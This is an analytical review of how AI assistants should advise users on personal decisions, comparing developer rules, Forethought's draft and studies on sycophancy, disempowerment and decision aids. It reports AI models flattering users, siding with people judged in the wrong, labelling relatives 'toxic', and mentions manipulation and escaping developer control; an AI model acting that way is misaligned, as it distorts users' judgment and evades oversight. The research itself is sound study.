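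The user who said on Sunday to send their letter on Thursday night, whatever they said before then, has made a similar rule. If they write "Wait, don't send it" on Thursday, an assistant that followed the sweets example would remind them of Sunday's instruction, ask whether they meant to override it, and hold the letter if they said yes. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, at least by making an override considerably harder. One confirming question is weak protection for someone who loses their nerve at the last moment, but it does protect someone who made a rule in anger and has since calmed down.

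OpenAI is stricter about limits that a user has set on an action. In one of its examples, the model books a business trip to London with a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. Clubic reports that the model must not cross those limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests. A model that believed the user would be better off staying in the job would likewise have no right to delay the letter.

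The rules against flattery include a case in which a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments instead of a slanted account that the user might enjoy more. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it guesses they would like to hear it. Similarly, the user who is angry with their manager has not asked to hear that the manager is a tyrant.

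thezvi criticized many of the new examples for having obvious answers, so that they teach little about hard cases. The angry email is open to this criticism, since nearly everyone has heard the advice to sleep on one. The difficult version is a letter that sounds angry but comes from someone who has planned to resign for months. "When appropriate" leaves that case to the model's judgment. In a case with no known history, the passage favors a brief question before sending.

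### Forethought's draft rules

On April 17, 2026, between the publication of Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's October revision, the AI research organization Forethought published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*. The note offers draft text for such documents. Its author spent a couple of days on it and called the conclusions very tentative. Part of the motive was concern for the public, because people who rely on AI advice may come to have outsized influence, and the advice they get could then affect everyone.

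In the draft, the AI is a caring adviser and the user makes the decisions. The AI should often ask clarifying questions, but give a recommendation if it has enough context. Because people tend to see decisions as a choice between two options, it should suggest others, including ways to get more information or help. It can mention biases, as long as it presents them as something anyone in the user's position might face.

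When a decision is unusually consequential, the AI can also question how the user is making it. It might ask whether they should decide quickly, alone or with the information they have. But the draft says the AI should answer a clear question when it can, and drop a reframing that it expects to frustrate the user. As a rule of thumb, it should ask itself whether the user would thank it, "either now or in hindsight".

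The AI may also raise ethical considerations that the user hasn't asked about, but it must say that it is doing so, for example with "One thing that I'll flag separately". How readily it should raise them depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user seems. If the AI disagrees with the user, it should give its view and its reason without lecturing, then help unless the request is harmful.

The author wrote four scenarios, described the answers an AI ought to give, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

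- The head of a leading AI company asks whether to pause development. The safety team can't show that the latest model is deceptive, but can't rule it out, and two rivals are reportedly pressing on. The desired answer offers more options, such as contacting the rivals or pausing for 90 days with set criteria. It warns that the belief in the company's superior safety culture is self-serving, asks what evidence would make the user pause, and suggests involving the board and outside auditors. The author rated the models' answers "fairly bad", because they mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned the process.
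- A senator's aide has to recommend two or three health bills out of about a dozen. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in the state. The desired answer ranks the bills by those criteria and separately points out that a bill on pandemic preparedness could matter enormously, though it is no political winner. A couple of the models mentioned this, but only in passing.
- An OpenAI executive is about to meet four teams that all want more computing power. AI now does most of the company's intellectual work, so dividing the computing power amounts to deciding how many workers each team gets. The desired answer asks whether a lobbying contest in a meeting is the right way to decide. The author found the models too opinionated and too absorbed in detail.
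- A product manager at Monzo, a British bank, feels an "itch" to do something else, perhaps start a company. The desired answer asks what lies behind the itch and mentions work with a social benefit as one possibility. The models did acceptably, but the author wanted them to explore the itch more.

The author also wrote out how the conversation with the executive might continue. The executive declines to change the process. Having questioned it once, the AI accepts this and recommends more computing power for the alignment team. It says its reasons include benefits to society as well as to the company. The executive dismisses the team's worries as science fiction and asks how to justify giving the team very little. The AI says where it disagrees, then helps write an honest explanation.

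The note's main finding, that the models seldom questioned how a decision was being made, is suggestive at best, because the same person devised the scenarios, wrote the reference answers and judged the models against them. Newer models have also come out since, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing in July 2026. The scenarios are still useful because three of them involve decisions that affect many people, where a brief prompt to reflect could do a lot of good.

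The draft's advice conflicts when applied to the resignation letter. Resigning is consequential, and the user is deciding late at night and apparently alone, so the assistant has reason to question how the user is making the decision. It could also suggest talking to the manager or transferring to another team. But the user gave a clear instruction, asked for speed, and would probably find a long discussion frustrating. One sentence about the bonus and one question would be a fair compromise. The rule of thumb about thanks "in hindsight" wouldn't justify more, because the paternalistic doctor also expects to be thanked later. Forethought's requirement of openness does prevent the worst abuse, in which an assistant manipulates users into being grateful.

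### Where the rules diverge

The table sets these rules against the five kinds of help: clarifying questions, information, prompts to reflect, challenges and steering.

| Adviser | Clarifying question | Information | Prompt to reflect | Challenge | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative doctor | Only about the patient's choice | All relevant facts | No | No | No |
| Interpretive doctor | Yes | All relevant facts | The central task | No judgment of the patient's values | Not intended, but possible |
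| Deliberative doctor | Yes | All relevant facts | Yes | Yes, including about values | Open persuasion |
| Paternalistic doctor | Little need | Selected facts | No | Little need | Yes |
| Lawyer under the Model Rules | Must consult about means | Must explain | May | Must be candid; may raise morality | No |
| Claude under the constitution | When the request is unclear | By default | Permitted | Yes, then respects the decision | No manipulation |
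| GPT under the Model Spec | When needed | Yes, including overlooked consequences | Where appropriate | Warns, then respects the decision | No |
| Forethought's draft | Often | Yes | Mainly when stakes are high | Directly, without lecturing | No |

The deliberative doctor is hard to classify. This doctor steers the patient toward a chosen conclusion, but does so openly and accepts a refusal, as in a challenge. Openness alone doesn't remove the pressure, especially on a sick patient who depends on the doctor. Anthropic and OpenAI allow their models to disagree with a user, but a model that set out to change the user's values would be harder to reconcile with Anthropic's hope of helping people by their own lights or with OpenAI's description of human agency.

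Some of the help in the table also serves people other than the one asking. The deliberative doctor recommends a trial partly for the sake of future patients, and Forethought wants the senator's aide to hear about pandemics even though the senator's criteria leave them out. Forethought's author accepted that raising such considerations can make an assistant less helpful. Intent alignment gives an assistant a reason to mention them only if the user would want to know, as many senators' aides would. Otherwise, the reason has to be concern for other people.

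## Evidence on approval, regret and help with thinking

A user may rate an assistant highly at midnight for praising an angry resignation letter, and resent the praise by morning. Researchers can look for such gaps between immediate approval and later endorsement. They can also test premise 4 of the five-premise argument, that reflection tends to correct people's mistakes about what they want. They can't settle what "want" means, because choosing what to measure already assumes a meaning. A rating given during a conversation is evidence about the narrow want. Later regret, or a mismatch between a choice and the person's values, is better evidence about the idealized want.

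### Approval during a conversation

An AI model is sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how this affects people's judgment, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a personal conflict described on an online forum, on the side that forum members had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that side's actions. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in an eight-round chat with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

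After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Both effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and after the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use the model again.

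*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported two of these experiments. The experiment added in 2026 tested whether it matters who people think wrote the reply. Participants trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but sycophancy changed their judgment just as much when they believed an AI had written it.

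A flattering reply can therefore earn a higher rating while making people less likely to reconsider. This isn't yet evidence of regret, because Cheng and colleagues measured everything straight away. Someone who refused to apologize might still stand by that decision a year later. The forum's verdict is also other people's judgment of the user, whereas intent alignment depends on what the user would think.

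Another result bears more directly on what users themselves want. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a non-sycophantic one. If the missing point of view would have changed their minds, leaving it out was a mistake in Christiano's sense. But the non-sycophantic replies openly disapproved of the user, which may have pressured some people into apologizing when they didn't need to. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

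*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In the paper's longest study, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful and expressed stronger intentions to act on the advice, but did not become significantly more certain of their views. The extra conviction that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the disapproving replies they used for comparison.

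By the end, people in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic group still spent as much time with other people as before. The AI made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did, and this statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. These users liked each conversation but were a little worse off overall. However, the difference is small, and nobody asked participants whether they would have preferred a less agreeable AI if they had known about this effect.

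People do not always prefer agreement. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked to all three kinds of AI without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often saying it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found a modest preference for an adviser that reasons from the user's own values, even if it reaches the opposite conclusion. The 121 participants chose such an adviser in 40% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three options. A developer who collects only ratings of how pleasant a conversation was would still miss this preference.

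### Regret and what people do afterwards

Some users return to a conversation and say they regret what they did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found such cases by using automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study looked for conversations that could disempower users, meaning they could give users false beliefs, lead them to value judgments that weren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values.

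Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations analyzed. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users had Claude write complete romantic messages and advise them on when to send them, and appeared to use the text word for word. A few later returned and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

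Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users therefore tended to approve, at the time, of a type of conversation that some users later regretted. How often they regretted it is unknown, because the conversations show whether a user was sorry or glad only if the user told Claude. Another explanation they mention for the high ratings is that people may have a robust desire to defer to others. A shy user who was given a script and still approves of having had it a year later got what they wanted on either reading.

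In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in the UK talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and contacted them again two to three weeks later. Most had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group had discussed hobbies. At follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control group's high rate suggests that part of the 75.6% reflects suggestions that were easy to follow or a readiness to say yes.

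Participants were about as likely to follow advice with high stakes as advice with low stakes. Luettgau and colleagues judged the stakes by how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. Participants were somewhat less likely to follow career advice (64.8%) than health advice (73%). But in an experiment by Landes and colleagues, people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, cites this as evidence against blind trust.

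Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off. Discussing a problem temporarily lowered participants' well-being, with no lasting difference from the group that had talked about hobbies. Participants had only a single conversation, and the researchers filtered out harmful replies and told them to treat the advice with caution. Well-being is also closer to what Gabriel called interests than to wants. A person who follows advice to leave a miserable job may be no happier three weeks later and still be sure that leaving was right.

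*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating approval, use and outcomes as interchangeable. It cites a four-week study of chatbots by Fang and colleagues, in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The conditions the researchers assigned made no significant difference. Heavy use may have harmed people, or those who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. To learn whether users endorse an assistant's help, researchers have to ask them after they have lived with the results. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did this, but with only eight people.

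### Decision aids in medicine

There is far more evidence on help with thinking from medicine than from AI. A patient decision aid, often a booklet or website, describes a medical decision and the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them. It therefore both informs patients and prompts them to reflect. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a systematic review from the medical research organization Cochrane, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

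| Outcome, compared with usual care | Effect of decision aids | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice matches the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely (21 trials) | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 (107 trials) | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (25 trials) | High |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower (55 trials) | High |
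| Patient leaves the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (21 trials) | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference (22 trials) | High |

The result for matching choices is the best available support for premise 4. If a hypothetical 40 in 100 patients would choose in line with their informed values without an aid, one that makes this 1.75 times as likely would raise the number to 70. Aids that doctors used during a consultation lengthened it by only about a minute and a half.

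There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The measure depends partly on how informed patients are, so they may score better largely because they know more about their options. The match between values and choice can also improve either because patients change their choice to fit their values or because they describe their values in a way that fits their choice. A decision aid might encourage the second kind of change, which Simon and colleagues found in students choosing between jobs, and the patient would still count as having chosen well.

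*Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of 43 methods of helping patients work out what matters to them, comes closer to isolating the effect of reflection. It found that these methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by 4 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 6, and slightly reduced patients' inner conflict about the decision. The most effective methods used multicriteria decision analysis, in which people typically weight each consideration and score the options against it.

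An effect of 4 percentage points means that about 25 patients have to do the exercise for one more of them to choose in line with their values. This is close to the effect in the invented example of the midnight letter, where a prompt to reflect led 5 users in 100 to avoid a letter they would have regretted. The 4 points are a net effect, with any patients whom the exercise misled already subtracted. A benefit of this size is easily worth a few minutes of a patient's time before an operation.

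The much larger effect of complete decision aids suggests that most of their benefit comes from information. The trials measured different things, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. This fits the advice to mention the bonus before asking about the user's motives.

Reflection also has little to correct when people already choose well. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, another review, found only one study that measured whether people's screening choices matched their values. Their choices matched for 94.2% of those who used a decision aid and 92.7% of those who did not, which is not a significant difference. Even a perfect aid could therefore have helped only about 7 people in 100. Premise 2, that there is reason to suspect a mistake, was weak for these patients.

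The finding on regret is harder to explain. If aids help patients choose what they value, patients should regret their choices less, but their regret was about the same. Perhaps few patients regret their decisions with or without an aid, since people tend to accept what they have chosen. Regret may also depend mostly on how the treatment turns out, which thinking beforehand can't control. Or part of the measured improvement in the match between patients' values and their choices may not have been real.

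Both measures are reasonable tests of whether a person got what they wanted. The results suggest that decision aids work if the idealized want is a choice that fits the person's informed values, but give no sign that they work if it is the choice the person will endorse in hindsight. More trials would make both results more precise but wouldn't show which test is right.

The patients had also agreed to take part in a trial about their decision, and most had days or weeks to think. A user who has just told an assistant to send a letter immediately has not agreed to anything similar. The trials therefore support premise 4 for people who accept help, but provide little evidence about people who don't want it.

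### Getting an answer and learning to find one

Help that is best for the task at hand can be worse for the person later. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes an experiment in which 268 people answered questions about meals. Some answered first, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Others received feedback with an explanation. On a normalized score, people who saw recommendations immediately improved by 0.39, compared with 0.18 for those who got explanations. But when the researchers measured learning, the people who got explanations scored higher, at 0.35 compared with 0.12.

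A more recent experiment on diagnostic decisions had a similar result. Cabitza and Vicente gave 221 people one of three forms of AI support: advice, advice with a statement of the AI's confidence, or feedback after each case. On a later test without AI, those who had received feedback scored about 8 percentage points higher than those who had received advice alone, and about 10 points higher than those who had also seen the AI's confidence. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reanalyzes the data, treats this as evidence that the form of help affects how people behave afterwards, but not as proof that feedback made them better at diagnosis.

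Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in high school mathematics. One group of students had unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4, and another had a version with safeguards designed to make them learn. According to a summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, unrestricted access improved students' work during practice but lowered their results when they later worked without the tutor. The safeguards largely prevented this harm.

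Giving students the answer to a practice problem fulfills their request, but it works against their goal if they are practicing to pass an exam. An assistant that serves a mildly idealized want should therefore find out whether a student is studying or just checking a result. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar distinction between users who want working code and users who want to learn to program. The experiment doesn't show what the students wanted, and some may have cared only about finishing their homework.

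None of these experiments tested whether people who let an assistant think through their personal decisions become worse at making them. Researchers can measure whether someone's ability in mathematics or diagnosis has declined because those problems have correct answers, but there is no known correct answer to whether a particular person should leave their job.

### What questions do to people's thinking

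*Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 128 adults who were in the middle of a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, have a child or move to another country. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then spent at least ten turns with a conversational agent that asked questions and refused to give advice.

Half of the participants used an agent called ReflectiMate, which keeps a running profile of what the user has said. It sorts each thought into one of three main categories: internal (feelings and values), external (facts and circumstances) and experiential (past experience). It then measures how much attention each category has received:

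*attention to a category = number of thoughts in it + number of supporting details attached to those thoughts*

Suppose a user who is thinking of resigning writes down three feelings about the job, with two supporting details, and one remark about their savings. The internal category scores 5, the external category 1 and the experiential category 0. ReflectiMate can broaden the user's thinking with a question about the experiential category, such as what they have learned from earlier job changes, or deepen an undeveloped thought by asking what they meant about their savings. It chooses between the two kinds of question partly at random, and asks less about thoughts the user has shown little interest in developing.

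The other half used a simpler agent, based on the same language model, that was instructed to broaden and deepen the user's reflection but kept no profile. Among ReflectiMate users, 72% agreed that the questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the other group. Most people in both groups said the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

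The agents also affected the words people used. With the simpler agent, participants used mostly analytical language, even those who had written in emotional or intuitive terms when alone. With ReflectiMate, they used analytical, emotional and intuitive language more evenly. Both agents had the same goal and neither recommended a decision, yet their questions led people to consider their lives in different terms. This is modest experimental support for the worry that two honest assistants could lead a user to opposite decisions about the same job by asking different questions.

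However, the study doesn't test premise 4. Tarvirdians and colleagues did not ask participants to reach a decision and did not follow them up, so we don't know whether either agent brought anyone closer to what they wanted. Counting emotional words shows how people write, which may differ from how they decide. Participants also rated helpfulness right after the conversation, and the experiments on flattery show that such ratings can be a poor guide to later benefit.

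At least ten participants complained that they wanted advice but got only questions. They had volunteered for a study of reflection while facing a major decision, so ordinary users would probably be less patient. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, but worry that early advice in a high-stakes decision could weaken the user's autonomy.

### What assistants and interfaces do by default

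Cheng and colleagues also tested how 11 AI models respond without instructions to flatter or challenge the user. They used 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. When members of the online forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

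These figures cover only responses that explicitly took a side. When asked for general advice, the typical model took one in 885 of 3,027 cases, or about 29%. The other 71% presumably include many answers that offered information, weighed the options or asked a question. The test therefore shows that models tend to be kind when they judge a user's conduct, but not how often they would prompt the user to think. The models date from 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI added its passage on angry emails to the Model Spec, so current assistants may behave differently.

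In some of the Claude conversations, the assistant neither asked the user questions nor deferred to them. It called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what they valued. Sharma and colleagues found a possible cause in how companies train models. They tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of a human judge. Its developers had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. Training on such scores would do little to encourage a model to ask the user a question instead.

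Similarly, models in Forethought's four scenarios seldom questioned how a user was making a decision. A better test would give current models many versions of the midnight letter, varying the stakes, the user's mood and how long they had planned to resign. It would record whether each model asked a question, gave information, challenged the user or simply sent the letter. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* regards acceptance of advice as too limited a measure of agency, and also proposes checking whether users understood the purpose of a recommendation, considered real alternatives and could decline or revise it. An assistant that asks a question users ignore could pass the first test but fail this second one.

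For *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) selected 134 interactive systems from academic papers published between 1996 and 2026. Two people scored each system from 0 to 2 on seven qualities that might support reflection, including whether users control the pace, whether the system lets them decide what an experience means, and whether it helps them question or reframe what happened. The average total was 5.7 out of 14. Only 12 systems helped users go beyond recalling or describing an experience.

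The 12 systems for human-AI interaction scored poorly, averaging 3.9, partly because of the scoring rules. One of the qualities scored is a physical or visual form that invites the user to pause, and an ordinary chat window automatically gets 0 for it. The AI systems also lost points because they supported only brief use. On depth of reflection they averaged 0.6 out of 2, close to the average of about 0.7 for all systems. Two of the 12 helped users go beyond description, a higher proportion than among the other systems. One framed its explanations as questions, and the other, MindfulDiary, helped people write a journal.

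Akhtar chose the systems as notable examples, not at random, so the averages may not be typical of AI products. The AI systems come from research papers and include writing tools, explanations of AI decisions and an experiment with a deliberately opinionated language model. The review is therefore better evidence of what researchers have tried to build than of what ChatGPT or Claude does when someone asks it to send a letter.

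In Akhtar's most useful finding for an assistant, systems that let users decide when to interact averaged 5.7 on the other six qualities, compared with 3.8 for systems that set the pace themselves. The difference remained after Akhtar allowed for the type of system and its physical form. It doesn't prove that giving users control causes them to reflect. The two scorers also agreed at first on only 62% of systems when judging who set the pace.

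Akhtar concludes that designers should let people choose when an AI answers, and does not count a forced delay as support for reflection. An assistant could meet this standard by offering to talk before it sends the letter, but not by imposing an hour's wait. But users who control the pace can skip the pause, and someone writing to their manager in anger is especially likely to do so.

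## Whether alignment research and wisdom research can be separated

People who call alignment research and wisdom research separate could mean at least three things:

- The two aims are logically distinct, so an AI could achieve either without the other.
- The two kinds of research need different methods.
- Different people can safely pursue them in either order.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, speed and braking are separate aims in car design, and engineers use different methods for each, but nobody should sell a fast car years before its brakes are ready.

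### Whether the aims are distinct

An assistant that converts 10 kilometers to miles is trying to do what its user wants, without changing the user's judgment. An assistant can also make a user wiser without trying to do what the user wants. Suppose a publisher pays a commission on every philosophy book that an assistant sells, and the assistant aims only at the commission. A user who reads the books may still become wiser. Serving users and making them wiser are therefore logically distinct aims. This is compatible with the five-premise argument, because helping a user reflect can be a means of serving them.

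Motive and skill are harder to tell apart in a particular machine. Vanessa Kosoy, who criticized Christiano's definition, raised the case of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers a person's goals from their behavior. If the AI starts with wrong assumptions about how people behave, it may infer goals that have nothing to do with the person's own. Kosoy asked where the line falls between being wrong about what the user wants and pursuing something unrelated. Rohin Shah thought the AI in this example was not intent-aligned, though he could see that the line was fuzzy. He expected most cases to be fairly clear to someone with all the information.

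Christiano noted that it may be meaningless to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it can't recognize or communicate with its user. An AI therefore needs some understanding of people before it can have the right motive. Helping someone decide whether to leave a job would take far more understanding than that, so this requirement doesn't make alignment and wisdom the same aim.

### The dispute over motive and competence

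Shah described two ways to divide the work of building AI that does what people want. Researchers could first define the behavior they want and then work out how to produce it. Or they could first build an AI that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed, which is how he understood Christiano's approach. Shah preferred the second because it puts the most urgent difficulty in one step. A well-motivated AI could still make mistakes, but he thought it much less likely to cause human extinction.

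Wei Dai agreed that separating motive from competence could be useful, but objected that putting two problems that Dai considered crucial and urgent under "competence" implied that they could wait. These problems were helping people understand their values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai felt that using "alignment" in Christiano's sense, even when everyone knew the definition, meant implicitly accepting Christiano's view of what mattered most.

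Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that he shouldn't have given the lesser urgency of the problems he had left out as one reason for preferring a narrow definition. He thought it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and it wasn't obvious to him that alignment was more important than those problems. But he kept the categories because the problems seemed to him conceptually different, and he wanted to discuss and try to solve them separately and compare their importance.

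Christiano's case for keeping separate names is convincing. Dai objects that helping people understand their values may be as urgent as giving an AI good motives, and stating that objection requires a name for each problem. The concession also matters, because it means that nobody can infer from the definition alone that help with reflection can wait.

Dai had granted Shah that a well-motivated AI would want to help people understand their values, but not that it would be good at it. Shah was less optimistic about defending people against manipulation, because an AI would probably need to be very competent to do that and would have to become so quickly. But he thought this problem was further away and therefore less urgent.

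### Sincere help that corrupts

Dai treated the missing skill as urgent mainly because an AI without it could damage people's values while sincerely trying to help. Dai compared people to badly tested AI systems. An aligned AI might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might offer them something part of their mind can't resist, like a stronger version of a video game or social media. Its moral arguments might also be persuasive but wrong.

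Suppose a user asks an assistant whether they owe anything to their elderly parents. The assistant wants to help, so it considers thousands of arguments and presents the one this user is likely to find most illuminating. The argument contains a subtle error that neither of them notices, and the user stops visiting their parents. The assistant wasn't steering the user, since it believed what it said and started with no conclusion in mind. To avoid the mistake, it needed to be better at telling sound arguments from merely convincing ones, and better motives wouldn't have helped.

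One AI safety researcher doubted that people are as fragile as machine learning systems, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a case is unfamiliar. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can be wrong very often in the short or medium run, and may eventually reach correct judgments only for the few people who are especially good at it. Cults and conspiracy theories might already be examples of people exploiting weaknesses in one another's reasoning, and Dai expected an AI that searched harder to find more of these weaknesses.

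This is an argument from analogy, so we can't use it to estimate how often sincere help would go wrong. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues offer some indirect support, since participants rated flattering replies more highly even though those replies made them less willing to repair a relationship. But flattery is a cruder failing than a mistaken argument made in good faith, and the experiments didn't test an AI that tried hard to help people think.

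Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how to describe the danger. Christiano spoke of people having preferences about how their values evolve, which Dai thought made the problem sound easier and less serious than it might be. Dai's reasoning was that if people have true values they can fail to discover, a future built on the wrong ones could lose nearly everything that matters, whereas if they only have preferences about how their values change, the future at least serves values that are still theirs. Christiano did not think his description made the problem easier, since people can be wrong about those preferences too. He avoided the word "corruption" because it suggests a clear line between good and bad changes that nobody knows how to draw.

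### How much philosophical skill alignment requires

In another online discussion of AI safety, the writer of the original post distinguished strong from weak philosophical competence. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those in metaethics that seem to have no empirical basis. Weak competence covers complex questions that have empirical answers nobody can test yet. Finding a clear framework may be the best way to predict those answers. One such question is whether a planned AI would do something that an informed version of its user would ultimately find terrible.

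The writer expected AIs to develop weak competence before they became strongly superintelligent. It would be useful for many tasks, and developers could select for it by posing questions in toy settings where they already know the answers. AIs with this skill could then help researchers keep later systems intent-aligned. The writer made no such claim about strong competence, or about building AIs that people could safely put in charge of everything.

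A reader pointed out that particle physics also fits the definition of weak competence, and that an AI could be superhuman at physics and still misjudge what people would find terrible. The writer agreed that training an AI in one field might not give it the general skill. An AI that excelled in several such fields without training in them would probably have that skill.

The reader then asked whether weak competence was part of intent alignment. The reader took intent alignment to concern what the user wants at present, which would exclude recognizing what a better-informed version of the user would approve of. But Christiano had also written that an aligned AI tries to do what H wants when clarifying H's preferences, and the reader couldn't tell whether this meant making H's present preferences clear or bringing them closer to H's idealized ones. The writer replied that weak competence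 was a skill useful for producing aligned systems, not a part of alignment. This didn't settle what Christiano meant by clarifying.

The answer to that question affects how much of wisdom research belongs to alignment. If clarifying concerns only present preferences, the assistant need only ask where to send a user's resignation letter. If it concerns idealized preferences, the assistant may also have to ask whether the user wants to leave the job or get away from today's argument. Christiano's other comments show that he meant something idealized by "want", but he doesn't specify in them how far an assistant should go in bringing a user closer to it. The writer's own example of an alignment question relies on an informed version of the user, so it also depends on an idealized standard.

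Joe Carlsmith argued in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that alignment needs some philosophical judgment early. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks of philosophy partly as a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. It doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to classify many of the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or escaping its developers' control, as undesirable. Manipulation is harder to recognize. People know it from advertisers and politicians but still can't say exactly when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. An AI that could predict how a listener would react to each sentence would constantly face unclear cases.

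Such an AI couldn't always ask people what counts as manipulation. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. The explanation could also determine the answer, if people would approve of the case described one way and object to it described another way. An assistant has this problem with the user who might stay in their job for the sake of their trainees, because asking whether it would be manipulative to remind the user of the trainees already reminds them.

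Carlsmith thinks many problems, including policy on settling space, can wait until people have safe AIs to help with them. The problem of manipulation probably can't wait, because people will rely on advanced AIs for alignment research itself, and those AIs will be able to manipulate them. On this view, alignment researchers don't have to solve ethics first, but they can't leave every question about good and bad influence to others.

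Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to be able to do philosophy well by default. He is more concerned about whether it will be disposed to use that ability in ways people would endorse. Dai worries about an AI that is well motivated but lacks the skill, which doesn't imply that he thinks motivation is the easier problem. Carlsmith doesn't assume good motives, but he accepts that having the skill earlier could matter a great deal. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism about the skill. Philosophy can proceed without experiments on the physical world, and AI could plausibly copy whatever lets people gain philosophical knowledge. The essay still predicts that upgraded versions of current models would leave some philosophical questions unsolved. If AI gains the skill late, Dai's worry applies until then.

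### Whether the methods differ

Alignment research and wisdom research need some different methods, but they can also share many. Carlsmith's proposals for teaching AIs philosophy would be familiar to alignment researchers. They include training on examples of excellent reasoning, having the best human judges evaluate the results, and using AI to help people assess work they couldn't assess alone. *Positive Alignment* likewise proposes changes to the stages of training that developers already use, from selecting data to testing finished models. Developers train models on written principles, or give them traits such as curiosity, mostly for safety, but the same techniques could encourage virtues.

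Alignment research and wisdom research differ mainly in how researchers can check their work. They can compare a forecast with what happened, or count how often a model agrees to help build a weapon. In ethics, as Carlsmith points out, no later event shows who was right. People may come to agree on an answer, but they could still be wrong. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that harm prevention has clearer criteria for success, and that tests for positive outcomes are only beginning to appear. Some research also belongs to only one field. The trials of decision aids in medicine needed no AI, and testing whether a model deceives its developers teaches us little about how to help a patient choose a treatment.

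Dai also warned that a solution for motive may not combine with a solution for competence. Suppose researchers build a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help the user. This solves the problem of motive, but the imitation is no more capable than a person, so they connect it to an oracle, a superintelligent program that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle causes a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful plan to answer it.

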